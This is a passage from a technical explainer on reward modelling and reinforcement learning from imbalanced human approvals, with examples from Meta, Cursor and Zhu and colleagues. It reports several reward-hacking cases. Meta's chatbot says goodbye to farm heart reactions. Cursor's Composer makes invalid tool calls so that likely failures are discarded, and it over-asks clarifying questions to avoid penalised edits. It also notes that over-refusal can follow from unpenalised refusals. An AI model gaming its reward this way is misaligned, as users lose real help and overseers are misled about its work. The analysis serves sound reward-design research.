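With g = 0.9, α = 0.69 and β = 0, the limit is 93%, however many drafts the agent produces. Agrawal and colleagues prove that such a limit exists whenever α is above zero, and that missed good drafts only slow the search when α is zero. When both kinds of error occur, missed good drafts also lower the limit. Raising β to 0.5 in the example reduces it to 87%.

### Resampling, reweighting and moving the threshold

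The usual corrections all change the balance between the two labels. Bayes' rule shows what they do:

odds of rejection given the command = (how typical the command is of rejections ÷ how typical it is of approvals) × (rejections ÷ approvals).

Resampling changes only the last factor. Resampling the log to half approvals and half rejections raises that factor from 30/970 to 1, which multiplies every command's odds of rejection by 32.3. Multiplying the loss on each rejection by 32.3 has the same effect. A model trained on a balanced log should therefore give a 50% chance of rejection to a command that the programmer would reject 3% of the time.

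The third correction keeps the training the same but lowers the threshold for flagging a command from a 50% chance of rejection to 3%. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, all these methods would flag the same commands, but they differ when there are only 30 rejections.

| Method | Change to the example | True chance of rejection when the model gives 50% | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
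| No correction | Train on all 1,000 decisions | 50% | Few commands ever reach 50% |
| Drop approvals | Keep 30 approvals, chosen at random | 3% | Discards 940 decisions |
| Repeat rejections | Show each rejection about 32 times | 3% | The model may memorise 30 commands |
| Reweight | Multiply the loss on each rejection by 32.3 | 3% | One mistaken click counts 32 times |
| Move the threshold | Flag commands above a 3% chance of rejection | 50% | Needs accurate forecasts at low probabilities |

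The best threshold depends more on how bad each kind of mistake is than on the base rate. If letting a bad command through is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the agent should ask about any command with more than a 1% chance of being bad. That calculation requires the probability that a command is harmful, but the classifier predicts whether the user will click approve or reject. Repeating or reweighting the rejections also amplifies rejections of safe commands, not just the useful ones.

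When the imbalance is mild, it may be better to leave the data alone. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at NVIDIA to answer yes or no to whether a response satisfied a principle such as clarity. A language model had extracted the labels from people's written comments, and 64.6% of them were "yes". The researchers then dropped examples at random until "yes" and "no" were equally common for each principle, which removed slightly more than half of the data. The score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on one reward-model benchmark and stayed at 76.3 on another. This is evidence against discarding data at a ratio of about two to one, but we can infer little from it about a ratio of 32 to one.

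New examples of the rare label are better than repeated ones. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges recommendations. Its human-labelled training data was severely imbalanced, which biased it towards the more common label, so the developers added examples of the rare label from earlier rounds of human annotation. A software team could do the same with rejections of work by older versions of its agent, as long as programmers' standards haven't changed since.

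A developer can also switch to training on pairs of steps. Agrawal and colleagues built about 26,000 pairs from the human labels in PRM800K, each contrasting a correct and an incorrect next step in the same partial solution. They raised the total to about 220,000 by counting a step from later in a solution as wrong if it came too early, such as giving the final answer to an equation before the working. On one benchmark, their full method cut the share of wrong steps that the model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

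The same method would produce many pairs from a permission log, since deploying a program before testing it is usually a mistake. But nobody rejected those early deployments, and some commands do no harm when run too early. The extra pairs would reflect the developer's assumption about the right order of work, so the developer should keep them separate from the programmer's decisions.

### Predicting heart reactions at Meta

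In an experiment, Meta trained a reward model on very rare approvals and then optimised a chatbot against it. The approvals were hearts, which Meta calls Love reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add one by pressing and holding a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The equivalent difference in thumbs-up reactions was associated with 5% higher odds.

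They assembled a million examples and raised the share with a heart to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label of 1 or 0. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on these examples as a binary classifier with cross-entropy loss. The model's AUROC was 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from a later period.

The share of hearts in the training data was far above the share in live traffic, so the classifier's scores need a correction. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in live traffic and 1 to 9 in the training data. The upsampling therefore multiplied the odds by 999 / 9 = 111 and added log 111 = 4.71 to every log-odds score. To recover the live probability, a developer divides the odds by 111:

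p_live = p / [ p + 111(1 − p) ].

A score of 50% becomes about 0.9%, and a score of 90% becomes 7.5%. Even a message that the classifier rates very highly will usually get no heart.

Each message's score has to be corrected before the scores are averaged. On a fixed set of prompts, the mean score of Meta's baseline chatbot was 2.21%, between the live rate of 0.1% and the training rate of 10%. Putting that mean into the formula gives 0.02%, a fifth of the live rate. Correcting the scores first would give a higher figure, because the few messages with high scores would then count for more in the average.

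The uncorrected scores worked well for ranking different versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues compared the mean scores of ten versions with the changes in heart reactions when Meta tested those versions on real users, and found a correlation of 0.95. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so this result is no evidence that the probabilities are right. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained to get hearts.

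In the next experiment, Han and colleagues trained three otherwise identical chatbots with different weights on the heart score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The table gives the results. The live figures come from at least a million prompts per version.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
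| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The evidence for the smaller increase is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. Some users give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

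The reward model had learned several things that Meta didn't want. It penalized valid refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has declined their request. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It gave its highest scores to warm, encouraging messages and farewells.

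Users often added a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". One user typed gibberish several times and got another goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Correcting the probabilities wouldn't have prevented any of this, because dividing every message's odds by 111 doesn't change the ranking, and farewells would still be at the top.

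### Scores that detect the type of conversation

The labels in Meta's data mix two things: whether a user liked the message, and whether that user reacts to messages of that kind. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the chance of a visible reaction as a product:

P(reaction) = P(liked) × P(reacts when pleased).

People may copy a good factual answer into a document but have no reason to copy a good reply in casual conversation. A model that counts every missing reaction as a dislike then learns that casual replies are bad.

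The researchers simulated such feedback from three datasets with known labels. On one of them, a classifier that treated silence as dislike explained 12% of the variation in the true labels, while their method, which estimates both factors, explained 31%. The simulation may make the method look better than it is. Reactions show only the product of the two factors, so a low rate could mean that people dislike the messages or that they seldom react. The method's guarantee holds only if it separates the two factors correctly.

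A later project at Meta had this problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from Bradley–Terry models trained on annotators' comparisons. The team also trained binary classifiers to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation.

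The ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier could therefore lower its loss by detecting the conversation type, without assessing response quality. Suppose half of the rated messages come from role-play, where 95% of ratings are positive, and half from image requests, where 60% are. A classifier that uses only the conversation type would have an AUROC of 0.75.

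Heart reactions clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so part of the heart classifier's AUROC of 0.85 may come from recognising these types of conversation. Calculating the AUROC separately within each type would show how much. The same check is useful for a permission log, in which programmers might approve nearly every test run and reject a third of deletions. A classifier that recognises only the word "delete" would score well across the whole log but be useless for deciding which deletions to allow.

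Nie and colleagues list three more biases in the classifiers:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the classifiers favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up reactions were common at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common too. (OpenAI had run into a related problem with sycophancy.)
- The classifiers relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the response they were supposed to judge.

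Balancing the total number of positive and negative labels would fix none of these problems. If they were balanced within each type, the reward model could no longer predict the label from the type alone, but users would still react late, and mostly to farewells.

The project's twelfth version failed in live testing. The measure of how many people used the characters rose by only 0.05%, and the measure of how much they used them fell by 2.9%. The team routinely measured how often a reward model scored a new version's responses above those of the previous one, and successful versions came out between 50% and 65%. For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new responses higher 70.7% of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

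Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. These limits come from a handful of releases, so they are more a rule of thumb than a tested threshold. Version 12 isn't a clean test of lopsided labels either, because its main reward came from annotators' preference pairs. After finding the biases and seeing version 12 fail, the team stopped using the user-behaviour classifiers as direct rewards. It still uses two of them, which predict thumbs-up reactions and continued conversation, to help rank candidate responses when selecting training examples.

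### When an offset cancels

Whether a base rate in the scores does any damage depends on what the developer compares. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of the quality of an action and an offset that depends only on the situation:

r(s, a) = quality(s, a) + b(s).

When the developer compares several actions in one situation, b(s) is the same for all of them and drops out. It also drops out of policy training with a KL penalty. If π_ref is the frozen starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

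π*(a ∣ s) = π_ref(a ∣ s) · exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The offset multiplies the numerator and Z(s) by the same factor, exp(b(s) / β), and leaves the policy unchanged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues rely on a similar argument for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. They use log-odds as the reward, so mild imbalance in the labels shifts all the responses to a prompt by about the same amount, and the subtraction removes most of the shift.

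The cancellation no longer happens when the reward is a probability. Two messages with 0.1% and 0.2% chances of getting a heart in live use would score about 10% and 18% after Meta's upsampling, which widens the gap between them from 0.1 to 8 percentage points. Their order stays the same, but if a developer adds this reward to one for helpfulness, the upsampling in effect makes hearts count about 80 times as much.

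Offsets do matter in comparisons between prompts. Nie and colleagues considered training on the prompts with the lowest average scores, assuming these were the hardest. But long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team instead chose the prompts whose responses varied most in score, because a shared offset doesn't affect that variation.

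The cancellation also fails when the policy can influence which situations it faces. A coding agent's actions determine which decisions come next. If its reward is the log-odds of approval, the base rate alone gives it a reward of 3.48 for an average command, so it can gain reward by taking unnecessary steps, as in Knox and Stone's positive circuits. A chatbot rewarded over a whole conversation could gain reward by steering users towards the topics on which they react most. Nie and colleagues avoid that incentive within a training run by fixing the conversation so far and training only the next response.

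Comparing responses to the same conversation doesn't help when a single response can change the conversation's type. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions also learned from several candidate responses to the same prompt, so a reward offset that depended only on the prompt would have cancelled out. But the reward model had learned that endings attract hearts, so a response to any prompt could raise its score by saying goodbye.

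## Setting the reward for approval and the penalty for rejection

The sizes of the reward and the penalty determine how likely approval has to be before an action is worth proposing. Suppose an approval earns a reward of *a*, a rejection costs a penalty of *b* and doing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance of approval, a proposal has an expected reward of

p·a − (1 − p)·b,

which is above zero when

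p > b / (a + b).

With a reward of +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, the threshold is 50%, so an agent that maximises reward will propose any command that the programmer is more likely than not to approve. Raising the penalty to 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and raising it to 9 raises the threshold to 90%. To get a threshold of *t*, the developer sets the ratio of penalty to reward, b/a, to t/(1 − t).

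### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, released a model trained on this principle in September 2025. The model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. It runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

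0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Cursor reported these figures for its own product, and they don't show whether programmers finished their work faster.

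Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. Size matters because short suggestions are easier to get right. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept from GitHub Copilot, an earlier tool of the same type, then used it to choose how much of a known solution to show for each of 164 programming problems. When the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the suggestion rated most likely to be accepted fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. At a flat 0.75 per acceptance, ten one-line suggestions accepted separately earn 7.5, ten times the reward for the same lines accepted as one suggestion.

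### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A threshold of 25% makes sense if a wanted suggestion is worth three times as much as an unwanted one costs. Mozannar and colleagues measure both in programmers' time, which gives a threshold of

(checking time + waiting time) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion).

If checking and waiting take 4 seconds, writing the code takes 25 seconds and editing the suggestion takes 5, the threshold is 4/(25 − 5), or 20%. In practice these times are hard to predict. The researchers' best estimate of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they chose instead to hide suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance. On past data from 535 programmers, this would have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected.

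Some rejections are about timing. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), 8.7% of rejections came within 0.3 seconds, before the programmer could have read the suggestion. Adjusting the delay before each suggestion cut that share to 0.36%. Penalising such rejections would make a suggestion less likely because it appeared at a bad moment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method, also counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer ignores it for 10 seconds.

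Besides acting or doing nothing, a coding agent can ask first. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyzed this choice for LookOut, an assistant that read incoming email and could open the user's calendar. The three options are separated by two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Both thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting.

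For the coding agent, let *q* be the chance that a command is good. Suppose a good command saves the programmer one minute, a bad one takes 20 minutes to repair, and answering a prompt takes 6 seconds, or 0.1 minutes. If the programmer approves every good command and catches a share *k* of the bad ones, the expected gains in minutes are

- q − 20(1 − q) for acting without asking
- q − 20(1 − k)(1 − q) − 0.1 for asking
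- 0 for doing nothing.

The table gives the resulting thresholds for *q*.

| Share of bad commands the programmer catches | Do nothing below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 60% (as in Yan's study of overreach) | 90% | 99.2% |
| 13.6% (as in Anthropic's study) | 95.1% | 96.3% |

The agent should ask about almost everything if the programmer is perfectly careful. When the programmer catches 13.6% of bad commands, asking is the best option only in a range about one percentage point wide, because a prompt takes time and prevents little harm. Showing fewer prompts could make each one more useful if people then read them more carefully.

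### What careless approval does to the penalty

The threshold rule uses the chance of approval, which can be high for a dangerous command. In Anthropic's study, people approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. A command that is certain to be dangerous therefore has an average reward of

0.864a − 0.136b,

and it stops paying only when the penalty is more than about 6.4 times the reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, it earns 0.73 on average. After 50 or more prompts, when people caught only about 5%, the penalty would have to be 19 times the reward.

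A larger penalty also discourages safe commands. If the penalty is 6.4 times the reward, the agent loses on average when it proposes an unfamiliar but harmless command that programmers approve 80% of the time. If programmers approve 97% of safe commands on average, a penalty between 6.4 and 32 times the reward makes the average safe command worth proposing but not the average dangerous one. Late in a session, the range narrows to between 19 and 32 times.

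Penalising harm that comes to light after the approval is more precise. Suppose the reward for approval and the penalty for rejection are both 1, and programmers later discover the damage from one in five of the dangerous commands they approved. An extra penalty of just over 4.2 for each discovery then makes the expected reward for dangerous commands negative, while the threshold for safe commands stays at 50%.

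### Making the threshold take effect

A threshold determines when acting is better than doing nothing, so the training data must include cases in which the model did nothing. If a batch contains only approvals and rejections, and the developer subtracts the average reward, the ratio of the penalty b to the reward a no longer affects the updates. With a share ρ of approvals, each approval counts as (1 − ρ)(a + b) and each rejection as −ρ(a + b). Rewards of +0.75 and −0.25 then produce the same updates as +0.25 and −0.75, although the first pair should give a threshold of 25% and the second 75%. The log of 1,000 decisions has this problem because it doesn't record when the agent did nothing.

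Subtracting the baseline from the rewards for approval and rejection, but not from the reward for doing nothing, causes a different error. With the log's baseline of 0.94, an approval earns +0.06 and a rejection earns −1.94, while doing nothing still earns 0. This raises the chance of approval needed to justify acting from 50% to 97%.

Researchers have tested the rule most directly on questions that a program marks right or wrong, where the model can answer or abstain. He, He and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, 2026) trained one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. An earlier attempt had failed, with the model abstaining about equally often at every threshold. He, He and colleagues traced much of the failure to GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation. In a group with half wrong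 answers and half abstentions, each wrong answer then counts as −1 and each abstention as +1, whether the penalty for an error is 0.1 or 9.

The researchers removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because the largest penalties made training unstable. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When the researchers restored the division, the model no longer responded to the threshold.

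The rule also assumes that the model can judge its own chance of success. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of the same form as Cursor's on machine-marked trivia questions. Changes to the reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement across three training runs. Training a separate model to decide which answers to release worked better. It released answers to 30.9% of the questions, with an error rate of 14.5%, while a filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. On a second set of questions, however, the separate model scored worse than never answering.

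GitHub Copilot also appears to have used a separate filter, which hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead trained Cursor's Tab model itself to withhold some suggestions. The trivia results are weak evidence against this approach, because Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for reinforcement learning, compared with 2,000 for the separate model. Cursor can learn from a vast number of human decisions.

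### Two failures in Composer

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In a live comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post also reports two failures.

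Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

Discarding an example has the same effect on a policy-gradient update as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, since both contribute nothing. If the baseline is 0.5, a discarded attempt has an advantage of 0, while an honest failure with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −0.5. As the model improves and the baseline rises, the penalty for failing honestly grows, while breaking the call and having the attempt discarded still carries no penalty.

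In the other failure, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never became the worse option. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's monitoring caught the fall, and Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula.

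Suppose an accepted edit gets a reward of 1, a rejected edit gets −2, and a question gets 0. If an edit has a 60% chance of acceptance, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question is better. If the answer would raise that chance to 90%, asking is also better for the user, because the later edit has an expected reward of 0.7. But if the reward stops at the question, this question gets 0, the same as one whose answer changes nothing. Over-refusal in chat models can have a similar cause, when bad answers are penalized but refusals are not.

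### Giving every outcome a reward

Any outcome without a score can become a way to avoid penalties, so the developer has to assign a reward to every way an attempt can end. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes training a bug-fixing agent, scores a malformed tool call at −1 and a valid but unfinished attempt at 0, so broken output is always worse than trying and failing.

Attempts that hit a length limit also need a score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the developers excluded such attempts to avoid punishing the model for being cut off. Many good attempts were long, so the rule discarded most of each batch and learning stalled. The developers fixed the problem by raising the limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that counting cut-off answers as negative made a reasoning model use fewer tokens and didn't prevent later gains. Both results come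 from automatically scored tasks.

Setting a penalty for questions is harder because some save far more time than they take to answer. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) warns that penalising the number of interactions can reduce users' effort but also harm the agent's work. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, instead base the penalty on the effort of answering. Their agent loses 0.1 for a question the user can't answer and 0.5 for one the user must research, and it gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy.

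With this reward, 75.6% of sessions on vague coding requests demanded little effort from the user, compared with 37.8% without it. A language model simulated the users in training. The formula also has a weakness. It raises any negative total to zero, so a session that earns nothing for the task gets the same score however many difficult questions the agent asked.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) rewards a small model for asking questions that are relevant to the task and that users can answer. The model helped resolve as many vaguely described software issues as GPT-5 did, while asking 41% fewer questions. The users were again simulated.

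Doing nothing doesn't always deserve a zero. When Tab shows no suggestion, the programmer simply keeps typing, but an agent that does nothing about a failing test has left its task undone. If doing nothing earns *n*, the threshold becomes

(b + n) / (a + b).

With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, lowering *n* from 0 to −0.2 moves the threshold from 75% to 70%. Setting *n* to −3 would lower the threshold to zero, and the agent would gain by proposing even commands that the programmer was nearly certain to reject. Making stopping too attractive can cause the opposite problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work in which models trained with an option to abstain learned to always abstain.

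The table gives one possible set of rewards for the coding agent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer approves the action and keeps the result | +1 | Sets the scale for the other rewards |
| The programmer rejects the action | −3 | Puts the threshold at 70%, given −0.2 for stopping |
| The programmer approves the action but later undoes it | −5 in total | Stops careless approvals from making harmful actions pay |
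| The agent asks a question | −0.1 if easy to answer, −0.5 if hard, plus the reward for what follows | Makes a question pay only if the answer improves the work |
| The agent stops and explains why | −0.2 | Makes this the cheapest way to give up |
| The agent emits a broken command or runs out of time | −1 | Makes both worse than stopping openly |

An agent with little chance of success will tend to end the task in whichever way carries the smallest penalty, so stopping openly should be penalized less than a broken command, a stalled attempt or a pointless question. The developer should also track how often each outcome occurs, as Cursor did with Composer's edits, because a sudden rise in one may mean its reward is too high.

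## Why lowering the probability of a bad answer differs from raising a good one

A reward of +1 and a penalty of −1 push an answer's probability in opposite directions with equal strength, but they affect the other answers differently. A reward moves probability from every alternative to an answer that someone has approved, whereas the probability removed by a penalty is spread over the other answers according to the model's existing preferences.

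### One update on three answers

A language model gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of answer *i*. The derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to the answer's own score, and −π(i) with respect to the score of any other answer *i*. One step of size 1 on reward times log-probability therefore changes the scores by

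- r · (1 − π(a)) for the answer *a* that earned the reward
- −r · π(i) for every other answer *i*.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to the right one and 0.1 to another wrong one. Penalising the first answer changes the three scores by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing these by their sum, 0.918, gives the new probabilities. Rewarding the right answer instead would change the scores by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1.

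| Update | First answer (wrong) | Second answer (right) | Third answer (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Penalise the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Reward the second | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The penalty helps the right answer only because that answer was the most likely alternative. If the third answer were the right one, the same penalty would raise it by 2 percentage points but raise the remaining wrong answer by 14.

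When a rejection lowers one answer's probability, the more likely alternatives gain the most, even relative to their starting probabilities. In the earlier example, the coding agent gave probabilities of 0.50 to the hard reset, 0.30 to setting the changes aside, 0.15 to saving them and 0.05 to deleting the folder. Rejecting the reset once changes these to 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06. This result is good only because the agent already ranked the two safe commands above deleting the folder.

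### Penalising an answer that is already unlikely

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training penalises the third answer. The scores change by +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.215 and 0.002. The first answer gains 0.083. Only 0.008 of that comes from the penalised answer, and the other nine-tenths comes from the second. If the second answer was the right one, penalising a mistake that the model almost never made has reduced the right answer's probability by a quarter.

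This follows from the formula, in which the penalised answer's score falls in proportion to 1 − π(a), which is near its maximum when the answer is rare. The other scores rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely answer's score rises the most, and that answer takes probability from the less likely ones.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that penalising an answer always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when the model is already confident and when the penalised answer is already unlikely.

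Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first fitting a reward model. The pairs came from fixed datasets, so the model itself would seldom have produced either response. Ren and Sutherland tracked the preferred responses, the rejected ones, rephrasings of both and several kinds of unrelated text, and all of them became less likely. The probability shifted to outputs the model was already most likely to produce. The sequence formed by taking the most likely next token at every position rose in average log-probability from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest this may be why some models trained with DPO repeat phrases.

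One remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected response before DPO begins, so that the rejected response is no longer rare when DPO starts penalizing it. Before DPO, a model trained this way was slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

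Fresh data limits the squeezing effect without any such preparation. When a model trains on answers it has just sampled, an answer with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in 100 attempts, so it is rarely penalised. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and lists its use of new responses in every round as one of the differences from DPO. Training on a stored log can keep penalising a rejected command long after the agent has stopped proposing it.

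### Training only on right answers or only on wrong ones

Zhu and colleagues compared their training on wrong answers alone with training on right answers alone. They used two models and 7,500 automatically graded math problems, sampling eight answers to each. Each kind of training used only some of these answers, so it had less data than GRPO, which learned from all of them.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the older of the two models. "256 tries" is the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts, so it falls when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

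| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers improved first-try accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did, without reducing the share of problems solved within 256 tries. Training only on right answers also improved first-try accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems it had occasionally solved before. The AIME results at 256 tries are weak evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

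The second model, Qwen3-4B, scored 94.0 on MATH with one try after training on wrong answers alone, and 93.9 after training with GRPO. With 64 tries, the scores were 98.0 and 98.2. Training on right answers alone didn't improve this model and made it markedly worse on two of the three tests.

Both models already had much of the ability that the training brought out. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, and in that mode it scored 94.5 on MATH with no further training. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with the mode switched off, so the penalties recovered an existing ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 tries. For nearly every problem, the right answer was therefore already among the alternatives that could gain probability when a wrong answer was penalized. When a programmer rejects an agent's command, the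 alternatives may not include an acceptable one.

### Why the two kinds of training diverge

On average, the two kinds of training should have produced the same update. Training on right answers alone gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, while training on wrong answers alone gives them 0 and −1. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the first pair of rewards gives the second, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

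The three-answer example confirms this. The model gives the right answer 30% of the time, so rewarding it changes the scores on average by

0.3 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) = (−0.18, +0.21, −0.03).

Penalising the two wrong answers whenever they occur gives

0.6 × (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1) + 0.1 × (+0.6, +0.3, −0.9) = (−0.18, +0.21, −0.03).

The difference must come from what the average leaves out, which is that training samples a few answers at a time from an enormous number of possibilities and takes many steps. Suppose two answers are both right and each has a probability of 0.5. If the model is rewarded for whichever one it gives, one step moves the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The favoured answer is then more likely to come up and earn the next reward, and the other eventually disappears. Training only on wrong answers changes nothing here, because the model has made no mistake. Zhu and colleagues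 count it as an advantage that the updates stop once a model reliably avoids an error.

They also argue that penalties leave the model's basic knowledge intact. The push on a penalised word is proportional to 1 − π(a), so a word the model is almost certain of, such as routine grammar in a wrong answer, hardly changes. Rare words don't get this protection. Penalties on them look small in the derivation only because it uses the gradient of the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies each step by π(a). In the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, penalising the rarest word would then move the favourite by only about 0.001. However, the training objective they used contains the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and the gradient of that ratio starts out equal to the gradient of the log-probability. Each penalty on a rare word is therefore full-sized, and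 the model is protected because fresh sampling seldom produces rare words.

The protection doesn't last indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. Their weighted version, which also trains on right answers but gives them a tenth of the weight, didn't show this decline. It also matched the best result on MATH when the model had one try at each problem. They tested only Qwen models, and only rewards that mark a whole answer right or wrong.

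### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO applies both signals at once. For a situation *s* with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ ∣ s) / π_ref(y⁺ ∣ s) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ ∣ s) / π_ref(y⁻ ∣ s) ] ).

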